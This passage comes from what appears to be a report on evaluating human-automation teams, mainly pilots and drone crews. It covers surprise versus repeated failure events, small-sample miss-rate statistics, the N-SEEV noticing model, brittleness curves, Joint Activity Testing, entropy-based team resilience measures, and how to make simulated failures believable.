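Comparisons within a study avoid mixing experiments. Three studies recorded how quickly the same pilots responded to first and later events, and Gore and colleagues found averages of 2.62 seconds for first events and 1.50 seconds for later ones. With only three studies, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .25). In the Berlin experiment, which gave the same critical fault to groups of equal size, a first wrong diagnosis also misled more students than a second. The first-failure effect is therefore probably real, but 19 and 27 points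 are not reliable estimates of its size.

Testers who borrow these numbers for a simulation should also check the formulas. Gore and colleagues propose calculating the miss rate for first events by subtracting 0.12 from the rate for later events, which would make surprises easier to notice. Based on their own counts, the formula should add 0.19 instead.

The pooled events were sudden, and many of the pilots were flying alone in simulated light aircraft. The results are therefore weak evidence about slow drifts, and a crew of two might miss fewer events. The researchers also looked at accident reports from real operations, but the pilots in them had nearly always noticed the problem eventually, and the flight recorders rarely showed when. They had records of how air traffic controllers at five centres responded to conflict alerts, but nearly all the apparent misses were alerts that the controllers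 had probably noticed and dismissed as false.

### What repeated events still measure

Newman and Foyle summarise an experiment by Hofer, Braune and colleagues (2000) in which twelve pilots each met 16 events over a series of take-offs and approaches. Some events affected a display, such as a frozen airspeed reading. Others happened outside, such as an aircraft on the runway, and some combined the two. Pilots missed 36% of the events when they used a head-up display and 26% when they used displays lower in the cockpit.

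By the end, these pilots must have known that things would go wrong, yet they missed about three events in ten. In a later study, McKay, Guirguis and colleagues (2002) told pilots that every approach would have one anomaly, and the pilots still missed significant ones.

Results like these are more informative when crews do badly than when they do well. If alert crews miss 30% of events, crews that expect nothing will probably miss at least as many, so the testers have found a problem without needing a surprise. If alert crews miss none, the testers still don't know how many events unsuspecting crews would miss. Even the inference from a bad result can fail when people tire, as they probably did in Thackray and Touchstone's two-hour radar task.

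Researchers can also use repeated events to compare two designs, since pilots are about equally suspicious with both. But with 12 pilots, Hofer's experiment didn't provide a very precise comparison. If half of the 192 events occurred with each kind of display, the percentages correspond to 35 and 25 misses out of 96. By a simple test that treats the events as independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. And a design that helps suspicious pilots may not help unsuspecting ones. A clearer map, for instance, is easier to compare with the camera, but it doesn't help a crew that never compares them.

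Diagnosing and repairing a failure depend less on surprise than noticing it does, so testers can measure them many times per crew. A common example is recovery from unusual attitudes, such as a steep bank with the nose down. The pilot closes their eyes, a safety pilot puts the aircraft into the attitude, and the pilot opens their eyes and recovers. Newman and Foyle note that this test is useful for comparing displays but can't show whether a pilot would have noticed the aircraft rolling.

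They describe one partial remedy, from an experiment by Gallimore, Patterson and colleagues (2000). The pilots flew in formation behind a lead aircraft, which gradually led them into an unusual attitude and then vanished from the simulated scene. Because the pilots had reached the attitude through ordinary flying, the start of the problem was less obvious, but they could still tell from the leader's disappearance that they had to act.

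A trial can also include an event more often if crews often meet it in service. Newman and Foyle discuss a trial in which other aircraft flew into view on half of the runs. They accept this proportion for ordinary traffic, which pilots often see, but would not accept it for aircraft straying onto a runway. By the same reasoning, a drone crew whose data link drops every day can meet several link failures in a trial without becoming unrealistically watchful.

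### What a handful of first events can prove

Suppose all 12 crews in the drone trial catch the drift. (Assume for now that it is the only event, so that it surprises all of them.) The crews have a miss rate of zero, but the true rate for crews like them could be much higher. If each crew has a probability *p* of missing the drift, the probability that all *n* crews catch it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving for it gives a 95% upper bound of

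*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 12 crews, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. A system that lets more than one crew in five lose its drone could thus pass such a trial without a single miss. The bound falls slowly as the number of crews rises:

| Crews tested, none of which misses the event | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
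| 299 | 1% |

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, testers need 59 crews with no misses, or 93 crews if they allow one miss. When there are no misses and more than about 20 crews, dividing 3 by the number of crews gives nearly the same upper limit on the miss rate as the exact binomial formula.

Bad results are imprecise too. If 6 of the 12 crews miss the drift, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 79%. The testers have clearly found a problem, but they can't say whether it affects a fifth of crews or most of them.

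Comparing two systems takes more crews still. Suppose crews miss 48% of first events with one display and 29% with another, the rates NASA found for first and later events. Testers would need about 102 crews per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. That makes 204 first events, more than the 195 NASA found in its search of several decades of literature. If the rates were 33% and 23%, as in the corrected comparison for events outside the window, testers would need about 316 crews per display.

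It is tempting to get round these numbers by counting events instead of crews. Five events for each of 12 crews make 60, which seems enough to show a miss rate below 5%. But four-fifths of them are later events, and responses from the same crew tend to be alike. A standard adjustment treats *m* crews with *k* events each as equivalent to

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations, where *ρ* is the correlation between two responses from the same crew. With an invented but plausible *ρ* of 0.3, the 60 events are worth about 27, and if the crews miss none of them, the upper bound is roughly 10%. Even that bound applies to crews that have already seen something go wrong.

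Routine performance is much easier to measure, because each crew supplies many runs and testers mostly want averages. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues write in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that simulations often involve only eight to ten pilots, which is usually enough for routine flying but not for off-nominal events. Wickens had earlier complained in *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise* (2001) that most attention research analyses typical behaviour, although surprising and atypical events trigger many accidents.

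### Ways round the limit

If the testers mainly want first responses, 60 crews for two hours each are far more useful than 12 crews for two days. For the bad-weather scenario, Newman and Foyle similarly suggest simulating only the approach, as one of a series, instead of a whole flight from Montreal to the Caribbean.

Short sessions give crews less time to come to trust the automation. The radar and Berlin experiments suggest this may be less of a problem than expected, since students quickly came to rely on an aid. But those students were learning a new task, and two hours can't reproduce the habits of an operator who has used a system for years. The best participants may be crews who already use the system daily, if the testers can borrow enough of them.

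**Different crews can face different first events.** Testers worried about five kinds of failure can give each kind to 12 of their 60 crews. Every crew is then surprised, and the trial covers all five kinds. The overall miss rate comes from 60 first responses, but the rate for each kind comes from only 12, so its margin of error is wide. The overall rate also depends on the mix of failures, so a comparison of two displays is fair only if both groups of crews face the same mix. Varying the event also helps when crews talk to each other, because one crew is unlikely to describe the event the next will face.

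The drone trial already does a little of this. The order of its four main off-nominal runs rotates, so each comes first for three crews. That gives 12 first responses, which the testers can report separately from the rest.

**Testers should record more than whether a crew catches the event.** Two crews may both catch the drift, one after 20 seconds and the other just before the fuel warning. Response times, eye movements and the number of checks capture differences that the miss rate doesn't, so they can sometimes distinguish two designs with fewer crews, but they can't show that misses are rare. Testers also need to decide in advance how to treat a crew that never responds, because averaging response times over only the successful crews makes a bad system look faster than it is.

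**Results can be pooled across many trials.** The NASA analysis shows that this approach is promising, but it works best when each trial reports its first events separately and states where each event appeared, when it began and what counted as a response. Some of the studies that NASA used did not separate first events from later ones, so the researchers had to use the average over all of them. A military test organisation could set common rules for its own trials and build up a set of comparable first responses. It should compare first and later events within each trial before combining the differences, because adding the counts would repeat the problem with the highway display.

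### Predicting misses with a model of noticing

The other way to make up for scarce data is to predict what people will miss. The NASA researchers did this with a computer model called N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing). It builds on the model described earlier, in which operators look most often at places that are conspicuous, easy to look at, likely to change and important to their task.

The analyst first divides the workplace into areas, such as the outside view and the main instruments, and gives each one numbers for these qualities. A simulated eye then moves among the areas about twice a second, favouring those with high scores. At some point an event appears in one of them. If the eye does not land on it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 glances, the model counts a miss. The analyst runs this 1,000 times, and the share of misses is the predicted miss rate. Wickens and colleagues set the expectation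 of an event at that place to zero for a first event and to 0.2 for a later one.

The model predicted miss rates for six conditions, which formed three pairs: first and later events outside the window, later events outside and inside the cockpit, and first events outside with and without the highway display. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the miss rates observed in the pooled data. All six were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. The model also correctly predicted which condition in each pair had the higher miss rate.

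This is better evidence than most such models have. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues reviewed 17 attempts to model pilot error and found that only nine had any data for checking the model and none included a proper quantitative test. They cite the N-SEEV work as a successful exception.

But the correlation of 0.73 rests on only six points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The points are also not fully independent, because the miss rate for later events outside the window appears in two of the pairs. The researchers originally settled on the 7.5-second cut-off using data from a laboratory experiment in which people watched for changes on a display, but they chose it here partly because it fitted these data best, which favoured the model.

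The model underestimated the effect of being first. The observed gap outside the window was 27 points, about 2.7 times the predicted gap of roughly 10. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the highway display may have inflated the observed gap, or that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones because the step from no expectation to a little matters more than it does in the model. The rough correction above also leaves a gap of about 10 points, which favours the highway display explanation, although with so few events the agreement may be a coincidence.

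N-SEEV also counts an event as noticed once the pilot looks at it. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed without taking them in, and a model of eye movements would have counted those readings as noticed. N-SEEV is better suited to a warning light than to a drifting map, which a crew may look at constantly without seeing that it disagrees with the camera. It models one pilot's vision only, and it does not predict diagnosis or recovery because it stops once the eye reaches the event.

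The model is most useful for deciding what to test. For example, the researchers used it to explore what would happen if pilots had to watch a traffic display to keep their own distance from other aircraft. It predicted that a pilot would miss 52% of first events outside the window, and 83% while also dealing with an engine failure. Such figures are not grounds for certifying or rejecting a system, but a tester with only 12 crews could reasonably use their first surprise to test that combination.

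## Brittleness and how to measure it

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events take a system past its limits. A miss rate measures how often crews overlook an event at one level of difficulty, so it doesn't show how performance changes as the difficulty rises.

Suppose testers compare two designs for a drone station. Each design combines a crew with vehicle-detection software, and the testers measure the share of vehicles the crew and software find together in six densities of fog. The numbers are invented:

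| Fog level | Gradual design | Brittle design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinnest) | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 84% | 94% |
| 3 | 78% | 93% |
| 4 | 72% | 91% |
| 5 | 66% | 52% |
| 6 (thickest) | 60% | 25% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

The averages are the same, but the gradual design loses six points at every step, while the brittle design loses four points up to level 4 and then 39 in a single step. If the software's specification covers levels 1 to 4 and the testers stay within it, the brittle design will average 93% and the gradual one 81%, so they will probably buy the brittle one.

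Brittleness is distinct from a low average and from unreliability. A design that finds half the vehicles at every fog level is poor, but it isn't brittle, because its performance doesn't drop suddenly as the fog thickens. Software that has a three-in-four chance of finding any given vehicle at every level isn't brittle either, though it fails often. The brittle design is very reliable up to level 4, so its crews have good reason to stop checking.

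Whether brittleness is a lack of resilience depends on which of the four meanings of resilience in Woods (2015) is used. A resilient system may rebound after a shock, absorb the shock without getting worse, stretch to cope with surprises beyond its normal limits, or stay adaptable over many years. Woods treats stretching, which he calls graceful extensibility, as the opposite of brittleness. A brittle system can still rebound. The brittle design may find 95% of vehicles again as soon as the fog lifts, but this doesn't recover the vehicles it missed in the fog.

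The curve can be summarized as one number. In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh borrow a definition from materials science and divide performance within a system's tolerance by performance outside it. With performance averaged and the tolerance limit set at level 4, the brittle design scores 2.4 and the gradual design 1.3. But if the testers stop at level 5, the brittle design's score drops to 1.8. Improving performance within the tolerance also raises the score, even if performance outside it stays the same. The ratio is a useful summary, but testers should publish the curve with it.

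Performance can also hold steady because the crew is working harder. As the fog thickens and the software misses more vehicles, the crew might search one drone's video by eye, then two, until they have no attention to spare. Woods calls this saturation and argues that testers should measure how much capacity remains for the next problem. They can estimate it with a side task, such as acknowledging radio calls. If the crew's response time rises from two seconds to eight between levels 2 and 4 while the crew finds almost as many vehicles as before, the crew is probably close to collapse. *EDGE*, a programme on this problem run by the US military research agency DARPA, aims to develop tools for designing and testing displays that help operators adapt a system in off-nominal situations.

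### What to record around an event

Five crews might respond as follows to the drift in the last run of the invented drone trial. The times run from minute six, when the error becomes detectable:

| Crew | Noticed a problem | Diagnosed it correctly | Responded correctly | Resumed normal searching | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 50 seconds | 70 seconds | 5 minutes | Saved |
| 2 | 35 seconds | Never (blamed the camera) | Never | Never | Lost |
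| 3 | Never | Never | Never | Never | Lost |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 50 seconds | Never (could not navigate by landmarks) | Never | Lost |
| 5 | Never | Never | Never | Not applicable | Saved by luck |

A pass-or-fail score would record two passes and three failures. Crew 5, whose false route happened to miss the enemy's air defences, would score the same as crew 1. The three failures would also score the same, though they need different remedies. Crew 3 needed something to draw its attention to the drift, crew 2 needed help working out which instrument was wrong, and crew 4 needed practice.

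Each column takes some care to measure:

- **Time to notice** ends with a remark, a question or an unusual check. A glance at the map isn't enough, because people can look at a reading without taking it in.
- **Diagnosis** is hard to observe, and asking about it during the run would give the event away. Testers can instead have crews report every fault to a simulated headquarters, in routine runs as well, so that a report is part of the job.
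- **Response time** ends with the first action that would fix or contain the problem. A crew that restarts the camera has acted quickly but has not responded correctly.
- **Recovery time** ends when the crew's performance returns to its range in routine runs. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of experts for the US Air Force, researchers often measure performance beyond an AI system's limits by out-of-the-loop recovery time. This is how long people who have only been monitoring the automation take to regain control.
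- **The effect on the mission** includes vehicles missed, fuel wasted and anything that happened to the other three drones. A crew can rescue one drone by neglecting the rest.

With enough crews, the stages show where a better design would help most. If crews must notice and diagnose the drift in order to respond correctly, the share that succeeds is

*P*(notice) × *P*(diagnose, given notice) × *P*(respond, given diagnosis).

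Suppose 90% of crews notice the drift, 60% of those diagnose it, and 90% of those respond correctly, so about 49% succeed. An alarm that led every crew to notice the drift would raise this only to 54%, while a display that made the diagnosis obvious would raise it to 81%. The calculation assumes that improving one stage doesn't affect the others, but crews that notice the drift only because of an alarm might be worse than average at diagnosing it.

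*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) similarly distinguishes between detecting an event, making sense of it and adapting to it, and recommends that designers use different display features for each. To be detected, a signal has to stand out from others that may mask it. To make sense of a reading, people need to see it beside past values and related data. For example, a low heart rate may set off a hospital alarm even though it is normal for a patient who runs marathons.

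### Joint Activity Testing

Researchers at Ohio State University have built a test method around the performance curve. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating people and machine together as the challenge to them increases. In outline, it works like this:

1. The testers choose measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, and a measure of challenge.
2. They assemble scenarios that range from easy to hard. In some the machine's output is good, in others it is mediocre or poor.
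3. People work through the scenarios with the machine's help and without it.
4. The testers plot performance against challenge, with a separate line for each arrangement.
5. They look for places where a line drops steeply or where people do worse with the machine than alone, and use the shape of the lines to judge how the system would handle scenarios they didn't test.

The line for people alone shows whether poor results in thick fog come from the software or from the fog itself.

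Morey, Rayo and Woods describe a large study of this kind in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical cases from intensive care and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient who had an emergency and low for one who did not. The participants worked under four conditions:

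- without AI
- with an AI prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- with the patient's vital signs, on which the AI had marked the relevant data
- with both the prediction and the marked data

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, so a loss of about 100% suggests that the most misleading predictions eliminated that ability. Adding the marked data to the predictions made no significant difference. The marked data alone had a similar but weaker effect than the predictions.

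The algorithm performed poorly on some of these cases that participants without AI had found easy, and its misleading predictions led people to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The nurses' strengths did not make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that lack of effort was not the reason.

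The figures also show how an average can hide such a result. Suppose, as a simplification, that every prediction is either one of the best or one of the worst. Taking the middle of each range, the AI adds 60% when it is right and subtracts 108% when it is wrong. If it is wrong one time in ten, the average is

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 = 43% better than no AI.

A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool. The average turns negative only when more than about a third of the predictions are as bad as the worst ones.

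The study measured how participants judged recorded cases, not how nurses treat patients whose condition is changing. With 462 participants, it can estimate the average rating of each case quite precisely, but ten cases are a small sample of what happens in intensive care. Nearly all the participants were students. Morey and colleagues argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But the very experienced radiologists described earlier resisted wrong suggestions much better than the beginners, and the 12 licensed nurses in this study are too few to settle the question.

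### How far the curve can be extended

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that offers the method for licensing, advertises predictions beyond the test conditions, including predictions of brittleness in rare but critical scenarios. Such predictions would be very valuable because no trial can cover everything, but results from brittle systems are the hardest to extrapolate. In the fog example, a straight line through the brittle design's first four results predicts that the design will find 90% of vehicles at level 5, but it finds 52%.

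Extrapolation works better if the tests go past the drop in performance, or if another measure, such as the side task, gives early warning. Deliberately including poor machine output helps, because it takes people past the point where the machine is useful. Even then, testers learn most about the kinds of difficulty they thought to vary.

The measure of challenge has to be independent of the results, because ranking scenarios by how badly people did would guarantee a falling performance curve. Visibility in metres is independent, but scenarios that are hard for software may be easy for people, as in the nurse study. Plotting the quality of the machine's output separately from the difficulty for unaided people avoids mixing the two kinds of difficulty.

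Some changes matter even though they don't seem to make the task harder. Singh (2025) describes simulations of people and AI dealing with hidden bombs, in which enlarging the map while keeping the density of bombs the same greatly changed the relative performance of some ways of dividing the work. A design that performed best on a small map might therefore not be the best on a large one.

### Perturbing a drone crew

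Another approach is to measure how a team changes in response to a sudden disturbance, or perturbation. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, by Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, reports two experiments with a simulated military drone. In 40-minute missions, a navigator planned the route, a pilot flew it, and a photographer took pictures of ground targets. They communicated by text chat. The navigator and photographer were volunteers who believed that the pilot was software. The pilot was actually an experimenter in another room, following a script that imitated the limited language skills of a real software pilot. This let the researchers control when and how the "software" failed.

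They injected three main kinds of failure:

- **Automation failures** removed information from a screen. In one, the photographer could no longer see details of the current and next targets for five minutes and had to ask the others.
- **Teammate failures** affected the supposed software pilot. It might keep asking for information it already had, misread an altitude, or leave a target before the photographer had taken the picture.
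- **Cyberattacks** made the pilot give false information and head for a place the enemy had chosen. To overcome the attack, one of the volunteers had to report it to an intelligence officer by chat.

The first experiment had 22 teams. After one mission without failures, each team flew nine missions, each with one automation failure and one teammate failure. The last mission ended with a cyberattack, which the researchers left out of the statistical analysis because it happened only once per team.

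To measure how a team reorganised, the researchers recorded its state every second. The state combined who was sending or reading messages, how people were using their controls, and what the aircraft was doing. They then calculated how varied the states had been over the previous two minutes, using a quantity called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the time the team spent in state *i*. A team that stays in one state for two minutes has an entropy of zero. If it divides the time equally among four states, its entropy is 2. A rise means that the team or its aircraft is doing more different things, which may be useful adaptation or just confusion.

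For each failure, the researchers noted when entropy first became unusually high or low, when it was most extreme, and when it was last unusual. They call these the initial, peak and end relaxation times. Entropy can be calculated for the whole system or for only the communication, the controls or the aircraft, so it can show where the change happened.

Entropy was higher during failures than during routine flying, and higher during teammate failures than during automation failures. Better teams did not show a larger rise than worse ones, so the size of the rise did not indicate whether the change was useful. The timing of the change was more informative. In teammate failures, teams whose aircraft measures became unusual sooner needed less time within range of the target to get their photograph, with correlations of about −0.32 to −0.33. This modest relationship accounts for about a tenth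 of the variation between cases. Part of it may be automatic, because a team that gets its photograph quickly can fly on sooner, which changes the aircraft's state sooner.

For automation failures, the correlations were weaker and most had the opposite sign, with slower teams doing better. Of all 192 correlations calculated, 32 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about ten, so there is probably a real pattern, but any single correlation could easily be a fluke.

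The second experiment, with 30 teams, added harder failures and analysed the cyberattack. Teams whose aircraft measures peaked sooner during the attack scored better on the mission (a correlation of −0.53). With so few teams, the true correlation could plausibly range from −0.2 to −0.75. When the researchers cut the photographer's messages to the pilot, they found no significant correlations.

The researchers judged what was unusual by comparing each moment with the rest of the same failure, not with routine flying, so that every failure would yield all three times. The end time is therefore not a recovery time in the ordinary sense, because even a team that never recovers receives one.

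They also measured recovery by comparing a team's efficiency at the target affected by the failure with its efficiency at the next target. On a scale up to 1,000, one team scored 622 and then 935, a gain of 313. Another scored 938 and then 974, a gain of only 36, because the failure had barely affected it. A team that did badly at both targets would also have a small gain. Grimm and colleagues therefore sorted the teams in both experiments by their most common pattern:

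| At the affected target | At the next target | Interpretation | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Withstood the failure | 29 |
| Good | Poor | Coped at first, then declined | 0 |
| Poor | Good | Recovered | 9 |
| Poor | Poor | Did not recover | 19 |

(The counts add up to 57, although the experiments had 52 teams. Perhaps some teams had two equally common patterns.)

A third of the entries are in the last row, so failure to recover was common. Many of the teams that failed to recover would have ranked with the best teams on gain alone.

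### Choosing between a curve and a surprise

The National Academies' committee considered an earlier version of this perturbation method in 2022 and judged such work promising, but said researchers still needed to develop and validate practical ways to measure resilience. The later drone experiments provide some of that validation, though their mixed correlations don't yet justify using entropy to accept or reject a system. For now, a record of when a crew noticed, diagnosed and fixed a problem is easier to interpret than entropy.

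Joint Activity Testing is better for finding where performance collapses, because it compares many levels of difficulty. But participants who work through a series of hard scenarios soon expect trouble, even if the testers shuffle the order. The method is also slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone.

A rare perturbation can surprise a crew, but each crew then provides only one point on the curve. The drone experiments don't fully benefit from surprise, since every mission after the first contained at least two failures.

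Testers who want both can vary the difficulty of the surprise between crews. With 60 crews, they could assign 12 crews to each of five drift speeds, with the drift as the only off-nominal event in a routine session. This produces a curve made entirely of first responses. After its surprise, each crew can face a series of drifts at all five speeds, which gives a second, more precise curve for crews that know what to look for.

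Comparing the curves would show whether suspicion raises performance a little across the whole range or shifts the point at which performance collapses. If alert crews start missing drifts below half a metre per second, but surprised crews miss them at two metres per second, a trial that used only repeated events would badly overestimate the safe range.

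## Whether a staged surprise can stand for a real one

Even a performance curve made entirely of first responses describes crews in a simulator. Suppose six of the 12 crews in the invented drone trial miss the drift, and the testers conclude that about half of all crews would miss it on a real mission. Apart from the small sample, they are assuming that the crews in the trial:

- did not expect the event
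- believed it, instead of dismissing it as a quirk of the simulator
- had as much at stake as a crew on a mission
- resemble the crews who will eventually use the system

What crews assume about a trial can make its miss rate too high or too low. Crews that expect trouble will probably miss fewer events than crews in service. But a crew that notices that the map and camera disagree may blame badly drawn simulator scenery and say nothing, and the testers will count a miss that would not have happened on a real mission.

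### The same fault in a simulator and in the air

Few researchers have staged the same failure in a simulator and in flight. Newman and Foyle describe a case that comes close, involving head-up displays, whose symbols should line up with the world outside. In a simulator experiment, Naish (1964) deliberately misaligned the display with the runway on one run. All the pilots ignored the display and flew to the runway by eye.

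In the 1970s, Newman flight-tested a head-up display as an aid for catching objects in mid-air. A gyroscope error accidentally misaligned the symbols, and the pilot followed the display instead of the outside view and got into a hazardous situation. Ross then misaligned the gyroscope on purpose in a follow-on flight study, and those pilots also followed the display.

Anyone who had only the simulator result would have concluded that pilots can be relied on to catch a misaligned display. Repeated exposure can't explain the difference between the simulator and flight results, because each pilot met the misalignment only once in a series of runs. Naish's pilots may have been more sceptical because they knew the display was being tested, but the pilots in the air knew that too. The tasks also differed, and a runway may be easier to aim for by eye than an object in mid-air. Newman and Foyle don't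 give the size of the misalignments or the number of pilots, so the contrast is a good reason for caution, but we can't use it to estimate how far off simulator results are.

The accident also lets testers compare a staged failure with a real one, which they can seldom do. Ross's staged failure drew the same response as the real one, which suggests that staging a failure need not change how people respond to it. The simulator, or the task the pilots did in it, seems to have mattered more than the staging.

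Simulators can also make pilots look worse than they are. In the runway experiment by Fischer and colleagues, some pilots with a head-up display never saw the obstacle. But in a later flight test by Anderson and Newman (1994), pilots using one tended to spot other aircraft before the safety pilot, whose job was to look for them. Newman and Foyle think the results differ partly because pilots look for other aircraft throughout a flight in clear weather but rarely expect one on the runway. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to simulator results, because they don't know whether the simulator overstates or understates pilots' performance.

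### What the participants expected

Participants may know that something will go wrong, what it will be, or when it will happen. In ordinary emergency practice, they know all three. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator. When the emergencies matched those in training, all 18 responded correctly to every one, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

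With 18 successes out of 18, the formula in the section on small samples puts the failure rate below about 15% with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to emergencies that are presented as they are in training. Geven's explanation is that drills don't give practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take.

The experiment by Casner's team doesn't show how much of the harm came from surprise, because an unfamiliar version of an emergency may also be a harder one. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, note that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised. Landman's team addressed both problems in an experiment in which twenty airline pilots met the same aerodynamic stall twice, once with a warning and once without. A strong tailwind cut the aircraft's airspeed by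 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge.

For the warned run, the researchers told pilots that a stall would begin as they crossed a landmark. As a cover story for the unwarned run, they said that the second half of the session would be about illusions of motion, and they used a questionnaire beforehand to ask about the pilots' experience of such illusions. During the flight, they told each pilot to climb at a landmark and pay attention to how the climb felt. The stall began about five seconds before the landmark.

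Pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised stalls earlier in the session. Ratings and physiological measurements confirmed that the cover story had worked. However, just as the stall began, the researchers asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. This took their eyes off the instruments, so distraction may account for part of the difference.

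Some cases fall between a full warning and a complete surprise. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) describes 17 business-jet crews in simulator training who chose their own scenario but did not know exactly what would happen or when. The helicopter pilots on Smith and Chappelow's training sortie were probably in a similar position, while Newman and Quam used a cover story so that their pilots had no warning.

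| Participants | Knew something would go wrong | Knew what | Knew when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned pilots in the experiment by Landman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business-jet crews described by Hancock and colleagues | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Smith and Chappelow's helicopter pilots | Probably | Probably | No |
| Newman and Quam's pilots | No | No | No |

A drone crew on a routine mission is in the same position as the last group, so results from the other groups are likely to be too favourable, particularly for silent failures.

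Testers can ask about expectations afterwards. It is best to start with a general question, such as what the crew thought the trial was about, because asking straight away whether they had expected a false map position suggests the answer. If a share *s* of the crews expected the event, the overall miss rate is

*s* × *m*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *m*₂,

where *m*₁ is the miss rate of the crews that expected it and *m*₂ that of the crews that did not. With invented rates of 10% and 50%, the trial will show a miss rate of 40% if a quarter of the crews were suspicious, and 30% if half were. Reporting the two groups separately removes this distortion but leaves fewer crews in each.

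### Surprise and startle

Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they find, and it can occur with or without the bodily reaction of startle. For example, a slow, harmless change may surprise a pilot without causing alarm. Startle can also occur without surprise, since a bang may startle a pilot who knew it was coming. Hancock and colleagues add that startle lasts from milliseconds to seconds, while surprise lasts longer. When a fault develops slowly, the surprise begins when the crew recognises it, which may be long after the fault began.

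*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes an experiment meant to separate startle from surprise. Twenty-six pilots flew eight short scenarios while pressing a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. In one scenario, lightning struck at night after the weather report had mentioned thunderstorms, which was startling but not very surprising. In another, the main flight display silently went black, which was surprising but not very startling. In a third, a bird strike set off a continuous false stall alarm, which was both.

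Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with a response 49 milliseconds slower. Once the analysis allowed for startle and for differences between scenarios, surprise had no significant effect. Surprise could still do harm that the number task would miss, because the task measures how quickly pilots process simple information, not whether they understand what has gone wrong. The researchers also suspect that their events were too simple to demand much thought. In the stall experiment, surprise did affect how well pilots carried out a procedure.

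The researchers also think their pilots were less startled than they would have been in a real emergency, because the pilots knew they were safe. A simulator therefore probably reproduces a quiet failure, such as the drifting map, better than a frightening one. To stage the drift, testers mainly have to reproduce the crew's expectations. The crew's reaction to realising that it may lose the drone is harder to reproduce, because fear could affect its decisions on a real mission.

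### What makes an event believable

**The event needs a plausible cause.** When Newman and Quam's safety pilot shut off the vacuum system, the gyroscopes behind the attitude and heading indicators ran down as they would in a real failure. If the researchers had frozen one instrument, an experienced pilot might have wondered why the other still worked. Similarly, if interference makes a drone's position drift, a second drone beside it should usually drift too.

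**Every source of information has to agree.** For a study of light-jet pilots, Burian and colleagues took a real weather briefing for the route and changed the weather in it to match the conditions in the simulator. They also accounted for the identifying letter on an airport's recorded weather bulletin, which has to change at least every hour.

*Aviation Human-in-the-Loop Simulation Studies* (Williams, Christopher and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller account of the same project. The researchers could not predict where pilots would ask for weather information, so they prepared a report for every automated weather station within 20 nautical miles of the route. A researcher read out a report only if the pilot had tuned to the right frequency. A drone crew might similarly ask headquarters where the drone is. The answer should be whatever a real headquarters would see, which may well be the same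 false position.

The way a trial is run can also reveal that an event is coming. In the startle experiment, the number task accompanied every event, so pilots could have learned to expect trouble when the numbers began. The researchers therefore also ran the task at other times in four of the scenarios. In a drone trial, an extra observer who entered the room only before a failure would give the operator just as clear a warning.

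**Confederates need a script.** Human-factors researchers use this term for people who seem to be part of the scenario but work for the testers. Williams and colleagues had air traffic control experts play the controllers, and a team member played a lost pilot on the radio. Their script gave the exact words of each message, the aircraft position that should trigger it, and what to do if the pilot being tested did something unexpected. The researchers sat about 20 feet behind the simulator, where they would not remind that pilot of the experiment.

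In *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*, Bürki-Cohen writes that instructors playing air traffic controller often politely wait for a crew to finish programming the flight computer before they call on the radio. A real controller can't see what the crew is doing and will interrupt, so waiting makes the crew's work too easy.

Burian and colleagues recommend trial runs throughout the design work, not just before the first participant arrives. Their project had several problems of the kind that rehearsal can reveal. The simulator could not display the thunderstorms one scenario required. Another scenario would have let pilots divert to an airport of their choice, but modelling all the likely airports cost too much. The team also recorded background radio chatter involving more than 100 aircraft but could not use it because of problems with the audio system.

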